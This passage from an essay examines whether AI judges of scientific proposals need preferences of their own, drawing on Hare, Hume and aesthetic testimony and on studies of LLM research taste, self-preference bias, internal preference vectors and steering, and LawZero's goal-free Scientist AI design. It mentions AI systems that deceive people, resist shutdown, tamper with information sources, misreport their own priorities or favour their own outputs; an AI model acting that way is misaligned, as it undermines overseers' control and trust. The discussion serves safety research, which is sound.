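A critic could accept all these numbers and still deny that Scientific Judge evaluates anything. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that when we make an evaluative judgment, we endorse a prescription or express a favourable attitude towards it, according to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he contrasted this with an "inverted commas" use of words like "good", where the speaker only alludes to what other people call good. A vegetarian who tells a visitor where to find a good steak uses the word this way. On Hare's view, a judge that picks the paper other scientists will cite is at most calling it "good" in inverted commas.

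That seems a fair description of Scientific Judge, which answers a question about citation counts. But the vegetarian can still be right or wrong about the steak, and the visitor can still have an excellent dinner. A foundation that wants to know which proposal best serves its own aim is asking for a judgment in inverted commas, one that applies the foundation's values and not necessarily the judge's. If "evaluation" means endorsement, a judge without preferences cannot evaluate, but it doesn't follow that its rankings are any worse. Hare's contrast doesn't apply to the outcome forecasters, because a prediction such as "Method A will beat method B on these three tests" neither endorses anything nor alludes to anyone's approval.

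The objection is stronger when applied to everyone at once. If every scientist cited only the papers she expected others to cite, citation counts would reflect only those expectations, and a judge trained on them would learn nothing about which research is useful. Predicting approval therefore depends on some people having their own preferences, or at least an independent view of what is good. But the judge doesn't need preferences of its own to predict theirs, just as a travel agent can book holidays for other people without wanting to go.

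### Taste at second hand

Another objection comes from aesthetics. Hopkins discusses Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, on which judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". On this principle, someone who has only heard from a friend that a film is beautiful can repeat the remark but is not in a position to judge the film beautiful herself. Philosophers who accept such limits are called pessimists about aesthetic testimony, and those who reject them are called optimists.

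Some pessimists think that testimony cannot provide aesthetic knowledge, while others think that it can but that using this knowledge isn't legitimate, according to *Aesthetic Testimony*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Jon Robson. Robson rejects both views and denies that testimony about beauty is any more problematic than testimony about most other things. *My Delicate Taste* also finds that none of the pessimists' arguments works against a plausible optimism, but grants that optimists have to explain why the pessimists' intuitions are appealing.

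According to the International Lexicon of Aesthetics entry *Acquaintance Principle*, Malcolm Budd argued in 2003 that a person can know a work is graceful from a reliable informant, but has to see the work to appreciate its gracefulness. If Budd is right, prediction can provide knowledge of what is good but not appreciation of it. A mathematician who reads proofs for pleasure would lose something by relying on a predictor, but a foundation choosing among malaria tests would not, because it wants to know which test will serve the clinics.

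Scientific Judge's verdicts are also probably not second-hand. Nobody tells it anything about the two papers it compares. It reads their abstracts and applies what it learned from verdicts on other papers, much as a new teacher might learn to mark essays by studying a colleague's old marks. It sees only the abstracts, which limits its experience of the papers, but giving it the full text could remedy that.

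Kant would also have objected to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony*, he thought definite rules were even less able than testimony to prove a judgment of taste, and he denied that principles of taste could supply such a proof. If the Judge's weights amount to such rules, it has no taste in Kant's sense, however accurate it is. But Kant was writing about beauty, which he distinguished from usefulness.

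### Where experts disagree or an idea is new

When experts are evenly split, they have no collective verdict to predict, and when an idea is really new, what they approved of in the past may be a bad guide. The results so far partly support this objection. Fable 5 agreed with the safety researchers' verdicts on 64 per cent of the pairs where most of the other researchers' scores matched those verdicts, and on 56 per cent of the 16 pairs where most conflicted with them. The accuracy of Wen and colleagues' system fell from 77 to 63.6 per cent on unpublished ideas. The samples are too small to say much about the size of either drop.

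David Hume faced the same difficulty in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), since people disagree about art at least as much as about research. His standard was the joint verdict of ideal judges, who have good sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a cask of wine. Both say the wine is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap, which proves the majority wrong.

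On Hume's account, the standard of taste depends on the feelings of ideal judges, but someone can learn to predict those judges' verdicts without sharing their feelings. An AI judge should then predict experts' considered verdict, which is what they would conclude after reading carefully, learning the relevant facts and hearing one another's reasons. Their current votes are only evidence of that verdict. The AI could disagree with most experts now and still predict their considered verdict correctly, if it had noticed a flaw in a trial that they would acknowledge once someone pointed it out.

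The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study could revise their scores after talking in pairs, so their verdicts were considered to a modest degree. Overall, their agreement with outsiders did not rise after discussion, going from 53 to 49 per cent. It rose only for verdicts in which they were strongly confident, from 59 to 68 per cent. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57 per cent. For the confident verdicts, talking may therefore have done more than cancel out random errors, perhaps because people discovered that they had misread something. But the researchers could also revise their confidence, so discussion may simply have helped them tell which of their verdicts were sound.

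Predicting experts' considered verdict on a new idea requires knowledge of the subject. Someone predicting what chemists would say in 1914 about Theodore Richards's atomic weights should have predicted a Nobel Prize. To predict what chemists would say once they understood isotopes, that person would have had to work out something about isotopes. The better informed the imagined experts are, the more the predictor has to know about the subject and the closer its task comes to judging the idea on its merits, but the task never requires it to want the idea to succeed.

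So far this describes a possible judge more than an existing one. Scientific Judge learned from citations, which scientists often give without much thought. The verdicts that researchers did discuss make up a test of only 92 pairs, and most models score near chance on it. A new idea might also change what scientists value, and then their considered verdict could depend on which arguments they happened to hear first.

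Some disagreements would survive any amount of discussion. Hume accepted that a man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. Baig and colleagues describe two researchers who discussed a proposal and agreed to differ. One favoured it because it was the simplest first step, and the other thought it lacked novelty. A good predictor could report that people who value novelty will choose proposal C and people who value a safe result will choose D. But if the foundation insists on a single winner and has not said which it values more, these predictions will not determine the winner, and the model's own leanings, if it has any, may decide.

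## Language models with leanings of their own

A language model may choose consistently even when nobody tells it what to value. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra looked for such leanings in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*. They summarised the goal, the hypotheses tested and the main results of each of 19 recent machine-learning papers. Eight models then chose between two next steps for the project. The paper's authors had recommended one, and the other came from the future plans in a similar paper. A language model had checked that this second option was plausible and different from anything the original authors had suggested.

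Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders. The models chose the authors' step both times in 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of pairs and the alternative both times in 15.0 to 36.2 per cent. Random guessing would give 25 per cent for each. In the other 12.5 to 28.7 per cent of pairs, the models' answer changed with the order.

Choosing the alternative is not necessarily a mistake. Authors may recommend a step because it suits their funding or their students, and other researchers recommended the alternative for their own project. In a pilot with ten people, participants chose the authors' recommendation in only 58 of 95 answers.

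The models' choices do look like leanings, though. Together they stably chose the alternative 169 times, and in 24 of the 80 pairs at least half of the models did so. In 130 of the 169 cases the authors' step resembled the summary more closely, so the models were not just picking whichever step sounded more like the project. When the authors wanted to put a method to practical use, the models often preferred to test it at a larger scale or in new settings. GPT-5.2 Pro, for instance, treated one plan to build a method into existing software as mere engineering. Trehan and Chopra did not adjust for how often each kind of step was offered, so their counts are only a rough guide to what the models favour.

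### Predicting the authors' choice

Trehan and Chopra then asked the models to predict which step the paper's researchers would choose. They asked this only where a model had stably chosen the alternative, and they could no longer run one of the eight models, Gemini 3 Pro, which left 157 cases. In 114 of them (72.6 per cent), the model predicted that the researchers would choose the alternative too. In 32 (20.4 per cent), the answer now depended on the order of the options, and in 11 (7.0 per cent), the model switched to the step the researchers had chosen.

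Ordinary changes of wording affected the answers about as much. The models kept 73.4 per cent of their stable choices when Trehan and Chopra deleted the sentence that called the model a research assistant, 66.9 per cent when they deleted the research goal, and 80.5 per cent when they reworded the question. Two models, however, responded more to the request for a prediction. GPT-5.2 Pro switched to the authors' step in 5 of its 24 cases, compared with at most one under any change of wording. Claude Opus 4.5 switched in 3 of its 21, compared with at most two.

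In one of Opus 4.5's switches, the project was a team of AI agents for scientific work that sent each task to the right agent 90 per cent of the time. When choosing for the project, Opus calculated that ten steps in a row would succeed only about 35 per cent of the time, and it decided to make the agents more reliable on long tasks. When predicting, it pointed out that the paper's weakest result was a simulation agent that received the right tasks only 75 per cent of the time, and that the results included nothing about long tasks. It then correctly picked the authors' plan, better software for coordinating the agents. At least in this case, Opus seems to have kept its own view of the project separate from its view of the authors.

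Most of the answers stayed the same. As with the safety proposals in Baig and colleagues' test, the cause could be either a leaning or a false belief. A leaning towards large-scale tests may distort a model's predictions, much as a football fan overrates his team's chances. Or the model may wrongly believe that researchers usually want to show that their method works at scale. That belief could even come from respect for the authors, if the model judges that a larger test would help the project most and assumes that competent people would see this.

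New information could help to show whether the model has a false belief about the authors or a leaning of its own. Suppose the model is told that they have published four papers on software tools and none on scaling. This should correct a false belief and improve the model's predictions of their later choices, whereas a leaning would continue to bias the predictions towards scale. One could also ask the model what a theory group and a start-up would each do with the same results. If it gives the same answer for every group, it is probably not using beliefs about any of them.

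A more direct test would change the model's leaning without changing the facts. If a prompt tells the model that it finds large-scale tests tedious, its own choices may change, but its predictions about other people should not. If they change too, the leaning is affecting the predictions. Trehan and Chopra's experiment was not designed to test this. They also did not ask for predictions in the pairs where a model had already sided with the authors, so their figures do not measure how well the models predict authors overall.

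### Judges that favour their own answers

An AI that ranks proposals for a foundation may also have written some of them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Such judges have several other known biases, including favouring answers for their length or their place in the list.

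Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that puts its own answer first may be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, solved this by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising American doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The measure for each answer was

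self-preference = average place given by the other seven judges − place given by the model that wrote it

Self-preference is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the others put an answer fifth and its own model puts it third, the score is +2. Every model favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 per cent of the competing ones, but its self-preference was only +0.97 because the other judges also thought its answers were the best.

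The results imply that the judges placed their own answers at about 3.4 on average. If the eight answers to a question have a true order, their average place is 4.5, so at least some judges ranked their own answers too high. The doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet clear which judges are most mistaken.

The bias does not look like loyalty. On 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues revealed who wrote each answer, and self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A judge that wanted its own side to win should have favoured itself more once it could see the names. GPT-5.6 Terra also scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, although it ranked them 2.22 places higher.

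A simpler explanation is that a model writes and judges by the same standards. A teacher who thinks every essay should open with a definition will open her own that way and give high marks to pupils who do the same, without any wish to flatter herself. Models from the same company might share such standards. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that all of them favoured their own outputs, and that models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another. Such a bias is a preference in the minimal sense of a consistent pattern of choice. It could come from nothing more than a false belief about what makes a good answer.

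### Fitting utilities to choices

Researchers need to measure what a model chooses before they can test whether an internal state steers its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. They found that the choices fitted a single utility function better as models became more capable.

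Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied this method to tasks. They drew pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks, which included everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Two models that anyone can download, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, chose which task in each pair to carry out. The researchers then gave each task a utility μ, choosing the values that made the observed choices most probable.

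This is much like fitting a reward model, except that the choices are the model's own and not those of human raters. The statistical method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who assumed that a thing's apparent worth varies a little around an average each time someone considers it. If the difference between two tasks varies with a standard deviation of 1, then

P(task i chosen over task j) = Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ)

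where Φ is the area under the normal bell curve up to that point. Equal utilities give a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives 84 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 98 per cent.

When a utility function fits a model's choices well, it shows that the choices are consistent, but not what produces them. A model that always chose the task whose first word came first alphabetically would be perfectly consistent, but nobody would say it liked those tasks better.

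### Three tests for an evaluative state

Gilg and colleagues therefore looked for something inside the models that tracked the utilities. When a model reads a task, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Gilg and colleagues searched for weights w and a constant b that turned the activations x into a prediction of the task's utility:

predicted μ = w · x + b

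The weights define a direction, called the preference vector, in the space of possible activations. The further the activations lie along it, the higher the predicted utility. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect.

A description of the task might be enough to make such predictions. If Gemma usually chooses mathematics, a detector of mathematics problems will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues give the example of ice cream, which a system could describe as cold or evaluate as good. They count a state as evaluative if it predicts what the model prefers across different tasks and contexts, if it changes when the model's evaluation of the same task changes, and if altering it alters the model's choices.

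To test prediction on unseen topics, they divided the tasks into 14 topics and left one out each time they fitted the weights. The correlation on the left-out topics was still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. Predictions from a separate network that encodes only the content of a text were less accurate. The preference vector also gave higher scores to true statements than to false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, although they had not fitted it to do so.

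To see whether the state followed a change of evaluation, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and read the score after a reply that carried out the request. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones when Gemma was acting as its usual assistant, but 1.15 higher when a prompt told it to play an evil character. The tasks and replies were the same in both cases, so their content alone cannot explain the reversal. The content-only network still scored the harmful tasks lower under the evil prompt, although the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01. But Qwen's scores did not reverse, and neither did Gemma's when read before the reply.

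Smaller changes gave similar results in both models. Gilg and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence biography for the model to adopt and changed only the last sentence, so that the character found TED talks on AI either fascinating or painfully dull. The score identified the matching task among 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. They also told the models to love mathematics and hate cheese, then offered mathematics problems about cheese. The prompt didn't specify how to weigh the two, but the scores still tracked what the models then chose.

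For the last test, they altered Gemma's activations while it was choosing between two tasks. They added the preference vector to the activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from those on the words of the other. At the strongest setting, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99 per cent of the time. Using a random direction instead had no effect. This steering did not work on Qwen, so only Gemma passed all three tests.

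These results point to an internal state that can steer Gemma's choices, as a desire would, and not just to a pattern in those choices. But under Stalnaker's definition, someone who desires a thing will also try various ways of getting it, and a choice between two tasks does not test that. The higher scores for true statements also suggest that the state reflects more than liking. Perhaps training rewarded the models for being both truthful and helpful, and they learned one rough signal for anything that makes a good reply.

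### The model's preferences or a character's

Gemma's scores changed when it played an evil character, so it is unclear whose preferences the vector tracks. Language models first learn to predict text written by many kinds of people. Further training then makes a chatbot write, by default, what a helpful assistant would say. When the chatbot chooses a mathematics problem over a cruel joke, it may only be predicting that such an assistant would choose the mathematics, just as a novelist can write a villain's choices without sharing the villain's preferences.

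Direction of fit makes this harder to settle. When a model is learning from existing text, a wrong prediction has to change to match the text, like an error in the detective's list. When the model writes, it has no text to match, so its prediction becomes the next word, as if the shop delivered whatever the detective wrote down. If Gemma strongly expects the assistant never to recommend a reckless trial, it will write the same sentences as if it wanted the assistant never to recommend one.

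We could try to distinguish an expectation about the assistant character from something like a desire by writing some of the assistant's words ourselves. For example, we could give the model a conversation in which the assistant has already recommended a reckless trial. A model that only has an expectation about the character should revise it and continue in the same spirit, while a model with something like a desire should try to take the recommendation back. Either response could have other causes, such as training to correct mistakes, but we would learn more from a series of such cases than from the model's ordinary answers.

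Gilg and colleagues found that Gemma's characters seem to share some of the machinery behind their preferences. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the usual assistant's, so a vector that encoded only the assistant's preferences should have predicted the evil character's choices no better than that. The assistant's vector did better, with a correlation of +0.24. This is weak, but in every pairing of the seven characters they tried, one character's vector predicted the other's choices better than expected. Steering with the assistant's vector also moved the other characters' choices, on average from about 5 to 95 per cent.

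The characters may therefore use a common scale of worth but rate different things highly on it. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences beneath all the characters. The vector also doesn't seem to measure obedience to the prompt, since steering with it could make the evil character choose helpful tasks. How far the sharing extends is less clear. The same sharing appeared in eleven characters that other researchers had trained into a small Llama model, but not in a sadistic character trained into Qwen.

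A related problem is that a small change of prompt can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One reply they consider is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so one may want to win at chess and have no interest in poetry, while another wants to write a good poem. Another possible reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads to different behaviour in different conversations.

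In the revised version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein add the case of AI agents that write software. These agents make long plans and revise them when they fail, and a desire to finish the job would easily explain this. But their goals come from a user's instructions, and the agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe begin every session with no memory of the last. Their behaviour may also come from a patchwork of training and prompts rather than one coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether these agents have desires, but they think people who define desires by internal states will find the question easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model.

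A foundation would have practical reasons to care which reply is right. If each conversation has its own agent, a good prompt might create a reviewer who wants only to apply the foundation's aim. If the model aims to please the user in every conversation, the reviewer may praise whichever proposal the foundation already seems to like. The foundation could test for this by hinting in one conversation that it likes proposal C and in a fresh one that it likes D, then comparing the rankings. A prompt may also have less influence than the foundation hopes, since most of the stable choices in Trehan and Chopra's experiment survived when they removed the research assistant's role.

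### Giving a model someone else's priorities

If a model can reliably put its own leanings aside and apply the foundation's priorities, it matters less where those leanings come from. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this with medical decisions, where they could estimate a model's beliefs and preferences separately. They described a patient and asked the model how likely it was that the patient had a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

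Suppose p is the probability of disease, m is the cost of missing it and f is the cost of a false alarm. If deferring is not an option, it is better to diagnose the disease than to rule it out when

p × m > (1 − p) × f

If a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above 20 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. So two models may both assign a patient a 30 per cent chance of being ill and still give different diagnoses, because they weigh the mistakes differently.

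Yamin and colleagues inferred which costs, including a cost of deferring, best explained each model's decisions. They then checked how often those costs, combined with the model's stated probabilities, would have led to the same decision. They also asked the models what costs they were using, and tried giving each model its own earlier probability estimates before it decided. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched in each case.

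| Model | Costs estimated from its decisions | Costs it reported | Costs estimated after it was told its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2 | 24.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6 | 58.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1 | 41.2 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3 | 54.8 | 85.0 |

The models were fairly consistent, though partly because they deferred almost every time in some settings. Their accounts of their own priorities were much less reliable. A foundation that wants to know how a model weighs a long shot against a safe bet would learn more by giving it test cases than by asking it.

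When the models were told what costs to use, their decisions usually moved towards those costs, but many fell short or went too far. The estimated costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. This happened most often with DeepSeek R1.

Giving the models better information also changed their apparent preferences. When Yamin and colleagues supplied the correct probability of disease, the models deferred less, as if they had become more averse to deferring. The researchers also predicted how much each model's decisions would improve. Their predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements when they assumed that only the model's beliefs had changed, and at 0.75 when they allowed its preferences to change as well. So if the foundation adds each proposal's chance of success to its prompt, it may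 inadvertently change how willing the model is to take risks.

### Having preferences and needing them

Language models have leanings, but they may not need them to judge well. Most football referees grew up supporting a club, but they don't need that loyalty to spot a foul. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, self-preference must have made at least some of the rankings worse. In Yamin and colleagues' experiment, the models' usual priorities may be part of why they did not fully adopt the ones they were given. Trehan and Chopra's results don't show whether the models' leanings helped or hurt, because nobody knows whether the models' choices or the authors' would have led to better research.

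Gemma might still need the preference vector to judge proposals, perhaps because it recognises strong ones partly through the same internal signal that makes it choose one task over another. The steering experiment shows that the signal can change a choice, but not that Gemma needs it to apply someone else's standard. One could test this by erasing the vector, asking Gemma to rank proposals by the foundation's aim, and seeing whether its accuracy falls.

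The result might be hard to interpret. Gilg and colleagues found that other directions also track the model's preferences, so erasing just one might have little effect. The vector also separates true statements from false ones, so erasing it might remove knowledge along with the preference.

Changing the character would avoid both problems. Researchers could have Gemma play its evil character and answer honestly which malaria test would save the most lives. If its answers were as accurate as the usual assistant's, accurate judgment would not depend on wanting the lives saved. There is some reason to expect equal accuracy, since a saboteur has to know which bridge matters most to do the most damage. If the answers got worse, researchers would have to check whether the evil character was lying.

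When the foundation has not said how it weighs a long shot against a safe bet, a model can still choose by its own leaning, but it could also toss a coin. The leaning would be better than a coin toss only if it tended to favour what the foundation would choose on reflection, or what really does the most good, and an accurate belief about either would help in the same way.

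## Scientist AI: ranking experiments without goals

Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed Scientist AI, a design for an AI with no preferences about how things turn out. It would explain data and estimate probabilities, and people would decide what to do with the estimates. Their main concern is that AI systems with goals could deceive people or resist being switched off. But they also expect Scientist AI to help choose experiments, which takes research taste.

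The nonprofit LawZero is developing the design. Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

### Explaining and predicting

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and weights each one by how well it fits and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions.

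Suppose a new dye might let a malaria test last six months without a refrigerator. Two theories of how the dye decays are equally short and fit the data equally well, but one gives the dye an 80 per cent chance of lasting and the other gives it 20 per cent. The inference machine should average the two and give a probability of 50 per cent. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training lets a network put all its weight on one theory, which would make its estimate far too confident.

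Most of the available data is text, which people write for their own purposes. A network that learns to imitate it may pick up those purposes along with the facts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how LawZero tries to prevent this by attributing claims to their sources before training. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true even though the original claim is false. The system learns from the attributed statement and estimates for itself how likely the original claim is to be true.

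The system treats value judgments the same way. It can assess whether Bengio prefers red, but not whether "red is the best colour". Similarly, it could assess "proposal C is promising" only after someone specified what C should be promising for. It could then estimate the chance that C will lead to a working test in 500 clinics, or that the foundation will regret funding it.

### Keeping goals out

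Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to fit its observations is not goal-directed, but it acquires a preference if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another.

Even a desire to be accurate could cause trouble, because a forecaster that wanted a good long-run record might try to make the world more predictable. If it reviewed grants, it might recommend dull projects with predictable results, or write a review so damning that it caused the failure it had predicted. The desire to rank proposals accurately is therefore harmless only if it is limited to the question at hand and doesn't extend to the forecaster's future record.

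LawZero tries to ensure this through training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require that the training data stay fixed and that no version of the predictor be rewarded or selected for what happens after people read its answers. They call this consequence invariance. People may still ask the predictor about consequences, including those of its own answers. The predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

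However, more than one forecast can sometimes be accurate. Suppose the foundation will publish the predictor's estimate for proposal C. If the estimate is above 50 per cent, good scientists will join the project and its chance of success will be 80 per cent. Otherwise they will stay away and the chance will be 30 per cent. Either 80 or 30 per cent would then be an accurate forecast.

LawZero leaves this choice to ordinary code outside the predictor, and people can inspect the rules the code follows. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the least committal forecast. If that means the forecast closer to 50 per cent, the code will publish 30 per cent and C will probably fail. The foundation would surely rather publish 80 per cent. It could write that preference into the code without giving the predictor any preference of its own.

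Training might also produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem in the 2026 safety case limits the probability of this:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how badly they do on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the predictor to misjudge 100 of the chatbot's messages to each user. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

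They offer these numbers only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. One mistaken belief, such as thinking that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce thousands of the errors together. The case for a predictor without hidden goals depends on C and R, but nobody can calculate either directly. Experiments could reveal that R is too large but could not prove that it is small.

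Much of the design is still a plan. The safety case sets out what the attribution of claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it leaves the experimental tests for later. LawZero has published experiments on existing language models in which researchers disturbed a model's internal activations at one sentence of its input, and the model could easily identify the sentence. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes using Scientist AI to monitor other AI systems and to help researchers with hypotheses. It also reports that LawZero is working on agents built on top of the predictor, which the safety case does not cover.

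### How much an experiment would teach

In the 2025 proposal, the system forms theories and proposes experiments that would help tell them apart. People carry out or simulate the experiments, the results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats. A second copy of the system would screen out dangerous or unethical experiments. Bengio and colleagues would have the system choose which experiments to propose using expected information gain, the average amount by which an experiment's result would reduce uncertainty. The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced this measure in 1956.

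Entropy measures the uncertainty. If a hypothesis has probability p, its entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment is

h(p now) − average of h(p after the result)

The dye has a 50 per cent chance of lasting, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A quick heat test gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether the dye is good or bad. After a good result, the probability that the dye will last is

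(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

After a bad result, it is 0.1. The entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, so the test's expected information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

With thousands of theories and possible results, this calculation would take too long, so Bengio and colleagues would train a network to estimate the answer. The system picks an experiment, picks a theory according to its probability, and simulates a result on the assumption that the theory is true. It then calculates

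log₂ [P(result if the theory is true) / P(result)]

For the heat test, this is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 when the test is right and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 when it is wrong. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53, the same as before. A second network then learns to propose experiments, favouring those with a larger estimated gain.

All of this uses probabilities the system already has and requires no curiosity. A system that craved information might even be a liability. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI designing real experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and they propose that it reason as if its own computations were outside the world it describes.

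But information gain does not distinguish important questions from trivial ones. Suppose a technician tossed a coin and left it in a closed drawer. Opening the drawer would show for certain whether the coin landed heads, so it yields a full bit, nearly twice as much as the heat test. If the system proposed the two experiments in proportion to their information gain, it would choose the drawer 65 per cent of the time.

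Designers could exclude the drawer by counting only information about certain theories, such as those of dye chemistry. Bengio and colleagues measure the gain over theories that explain the data, and they suggest that systems specialised in one science may be enough for much research. But someone still has to choose the science, and chemistry contains trivial questions too. For example, a perfect measurement of whether the third decimal place of some property of the dye is odd or even would also yield about one bit.

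The 2026 overview seems to drop the idea that the system would propose experiments. When two theories fit the data equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues write, the system "rests in that ambiguity" and averages the two. It has no drive to find an experiment that would separate them, and no user can give it that drive. This is compatible with the 2025 proposal if someone has to ask before the system calculates what an experiment would reveal, because the desire to find out would then be that person's.

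### What the information is worth

To rank the heat test above the coin, the system needs to know what someone would do with the answer. A small company is deciding whether to adopt the dye. It will gain 10 if the dye lasts, lose 8 if it does not, and neither gain nor lose if it stays with its present dye. These numbers are the company's utility function. The value of a test is then

average value of the best choice after the result − value of the best choice now

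Without the test, adopting the dye is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. Not adopting it is worth 0, so the company should adopt it.

After a good result, adopting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2, so the company should still adopt. After a bad result, adopting is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 8 = −6.2, so the company should keep its present dye and get 0. Each result is equally likely, so with the test the company can expect 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.1. The test is worth 4.1 − 1 = 3.1, which is also the most the company should pay for it. All of that value comes from the chance of a bad result, because only a bad result would change the company's decision.

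A large company would also gain 10 if the dye lasted, but it would lose 100 if the dye failed, because it would have to recall tests from thousands of clinics. Without the heat test, adopting the dye is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so the company should not adopt it. Even after a good result, adopting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it still should not. The large company would learn as much from the test as the small one, but the test is worth nothing to it because no result would change what it does.

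The large company would need a probability above 100/110, or 90.9 per cent. It could reach that threshold by running the heat test twice, since two good results raise the probability to 98.8 per cent if the errors in the two runs are independent.

| Experiment | Information (bits) | Value to the small company | Value to the large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat test, once | 0.53 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Heat test, twice | 0.74 | 3.19 | 3.55 |
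| Opening the drawer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second run adds almost nothing for the small company, but the large company gets no value without it. A judge that scored experiments one at a time would therefore advise the large company against even the first run, although the two runs together are worth more to the large company than to the small one.

The two companies' columns use the same probabilities. The payoffs enter only at the end, in arithmetic that a spreadsheet could do, so replacing 8 with 100 changes the ranking without changing any of the probabilities about dyes. The utility function is therefore an input, and a system can use it without sharing the preferences it represents.

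Keeping the payoffs in separate code also prevents them from distorting the predictor's probabilities, because the predictor never sees them. Yamin and colleagues found that language models often misapplied the costs they were told to use, and that giving the models better information changed how they seemed to weigh those costs.

If a company did not state its payoffs, the system would do better to report the value of a single heat test for a loss of 8 and for a loss of 100, and ask which loss applies, than to guess. If it treated the two losses as equally likely and used their average of 54, it would value the test at 1.8, which is wrong for both companies.

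A supplied goal can also turn a predictor into part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks the system what someone with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, and reports back what happened. Together, the user and the system would pursue the goal, even if the predictor had no preference about the outcome. The same could happen if a program always requested the highest-value experiment without consulting anyone.

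### Can scientists leave the values to others?

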